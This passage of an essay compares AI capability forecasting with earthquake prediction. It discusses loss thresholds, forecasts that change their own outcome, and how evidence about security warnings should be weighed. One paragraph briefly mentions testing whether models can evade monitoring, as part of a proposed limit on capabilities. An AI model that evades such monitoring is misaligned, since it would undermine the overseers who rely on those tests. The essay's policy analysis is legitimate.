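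The choice of pace matters for a forecast that OpenAI made from the same data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. Its best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in early 2027 at the recent pace, or in spring 2028 at the earlier pace. But "transformative" has no definition, and the link between loss and ability was fitted after the fact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

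Kaplan has the stronger argument about limits. Loss is a useful early warning, but a limit based on loss alone would be easy to evade. Kaplan's alternative combines loss with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. That would be harder to evade but also harder to turn into a clear rule, because someone has to decide what happens when the measures disagree. The exchange weakens the case for relying on one agreed scale, as seismologists can with magnitude. It also gives more reason to use an outside judge, because the companies control both the models and how they are measured.

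### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Acting on a forecast about AI can prevent the predicted event, which leaves the forecast untested. If companies agreed to stop training models at a loss of 0.71, nobody would find out whether transformative abilities appear at 0.70. An earthquake warning can change how many people die, as at Haicheng, but it doesn't affect whether the fault breaks. Iben Browning therefore could not claim that closing schools in Missouri had prevented the earthquake he predicted.

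People who forecast AI can affect what they forecast. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company described the delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular security incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Forecasts can also speed up progress, because investors who expect rapid progress pay for the chips that make it possible. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

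Suppose a company's security team warns of a 30 percent chance that thieves will copy a new model's weights within three months. Sceptics put the chance at 1 percent. The company delays the model and strengthens its defences. The team expects these steps to cut the risk to 3 percent. No theft occurs, and the sceptics say the delay was a waste of money.

The three months without a theft are almost no evidence for either side. After the repairs, the team put the probability of no theft at 97 percent and the sceptics put it at 99 percent, so the outcome multiplies the odds in the sceptics' favour by only 1.02. Even if the company had done nothing, the factor would have been only 1.4.

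The company could get better evidence by hiring outsiders to attack a copy of the old system. If they would break in 80 percent of the time when the team's warning was sound and 10 percent when it was not, a successful break-in would multiply the odds that the warning was sound by eight. Records of real attacks that reached the new defences and failed there would also support the warning.

Investigators could also look at companies that ignored the warning. If ten similar companies each faced a 30 percent risk of theft and did nothing, the chance that all ten would escape is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. On the sceptics' figure, that chance is 90 percent. Ten escapes would multiply the odds in the sceptics' favour by about 32, provided the companies were similar and the thefts independent. But some companies may have ignored the warning because they had less to steal.

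The response also has to be large enough to explain the miss. A six-week delay can explain why a milestone arrives six weeks late, or somewhat later if the delayed model was supposed to help build the next one, but not why it arrives two years late. A forecaster who mentions the effect of precautions only after the deadline has passed deserves no more benefit of the doubt than the VAN group did over its tolerances.

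An AI warning can change what people do, and so change whether it comes true. This weakens the case for scoring such warnings by hits and false alarms alone, and strengthens the case for writing everything down beforehand, including what the forecaster expects if people act on the warning and if they don't. Conditional forecasts, such as those in *AI 2027*, cover only one of those two cases.

### Impossible or only unachieved

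Seismologists never agreed on why they had failed. In 1997, Robert Geller and colleagues argued that whether a small earthquake grows into a large one depends on fine details of the rock that nobody can measure. Two years later, *Nature* held a debate on the question "Is the reliable prediction of individual earthquakes a realistic scientific goal?", according to USGS's *Predicting an Earthquake*. *New Statesman* (2001) reported that one geophysicist likened prediction to alchemy.

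*Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?*, a reply published in *Science*, argued that this went too far. It pointed out that 10 to 30 percent of large earthquakes have foreshocks days to months beforehand, and took these as a sign that the fault is preparing to break. That is a good reason to keep studying faults, but it did not show that prediction was within reach, because nobody can yet recognise a foreshock before the large earthquake happens.

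Main contrasts earthquakes with volcanic eruptions in *Tek Tek Depremleri Güvenilir bir Şekilde Öndeyilemek Gerçekçi bir Hedef mi?*, a Turkish translation of a text for the debate. Before Mount St Helens erupted in 1980, the ground moved by as much as a metre a day, gas and steam escaped, and thousands of small earthquakes occurred. Warning signs precede some natural disasters but not others, so failing to predict one kind doesn't show that another kind is unpredictable.

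Some events in AI are probably like volcanic eruptions and others like earthquakes. A benchmark score a few months ahead is more like an eruption, because people can watch the score rise. The day a particular research idea works may be more like an earthquake. If Geller is right that such events cannot be predicted, governments should stop asking for dates and prepare for a wide range of them, as engineers do when they design buildings for an earthquake that could come at any time. If prediction is possible but not yet achieved, it is worth funding more forecasting experiments and scoring them.

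One method that passed a fair prospective test would refute the claim that earthquake prediction is impossible. The claim that it has not yet been achieved but could be is harder to test, because it has no deadline and so no number of failures can refute it. LibreTexts' *Memories of the Future* says that earthquake research must eventually lead to prediction if it is to benefit society. But people's need for a date is not evidence that anyone can supply one, whether for an earthquake on the San Andreas fault or for the arrival of superhuman AI.

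The dispute does not weaken the case for applying seismology's rules to an AI forecast that names a date. Geller would give an untested prediction method no credit because he thought it could not work, and his opponents should give it none until it has worked. Neither position is a reason to think that AI will advance slowly or that it is safe.
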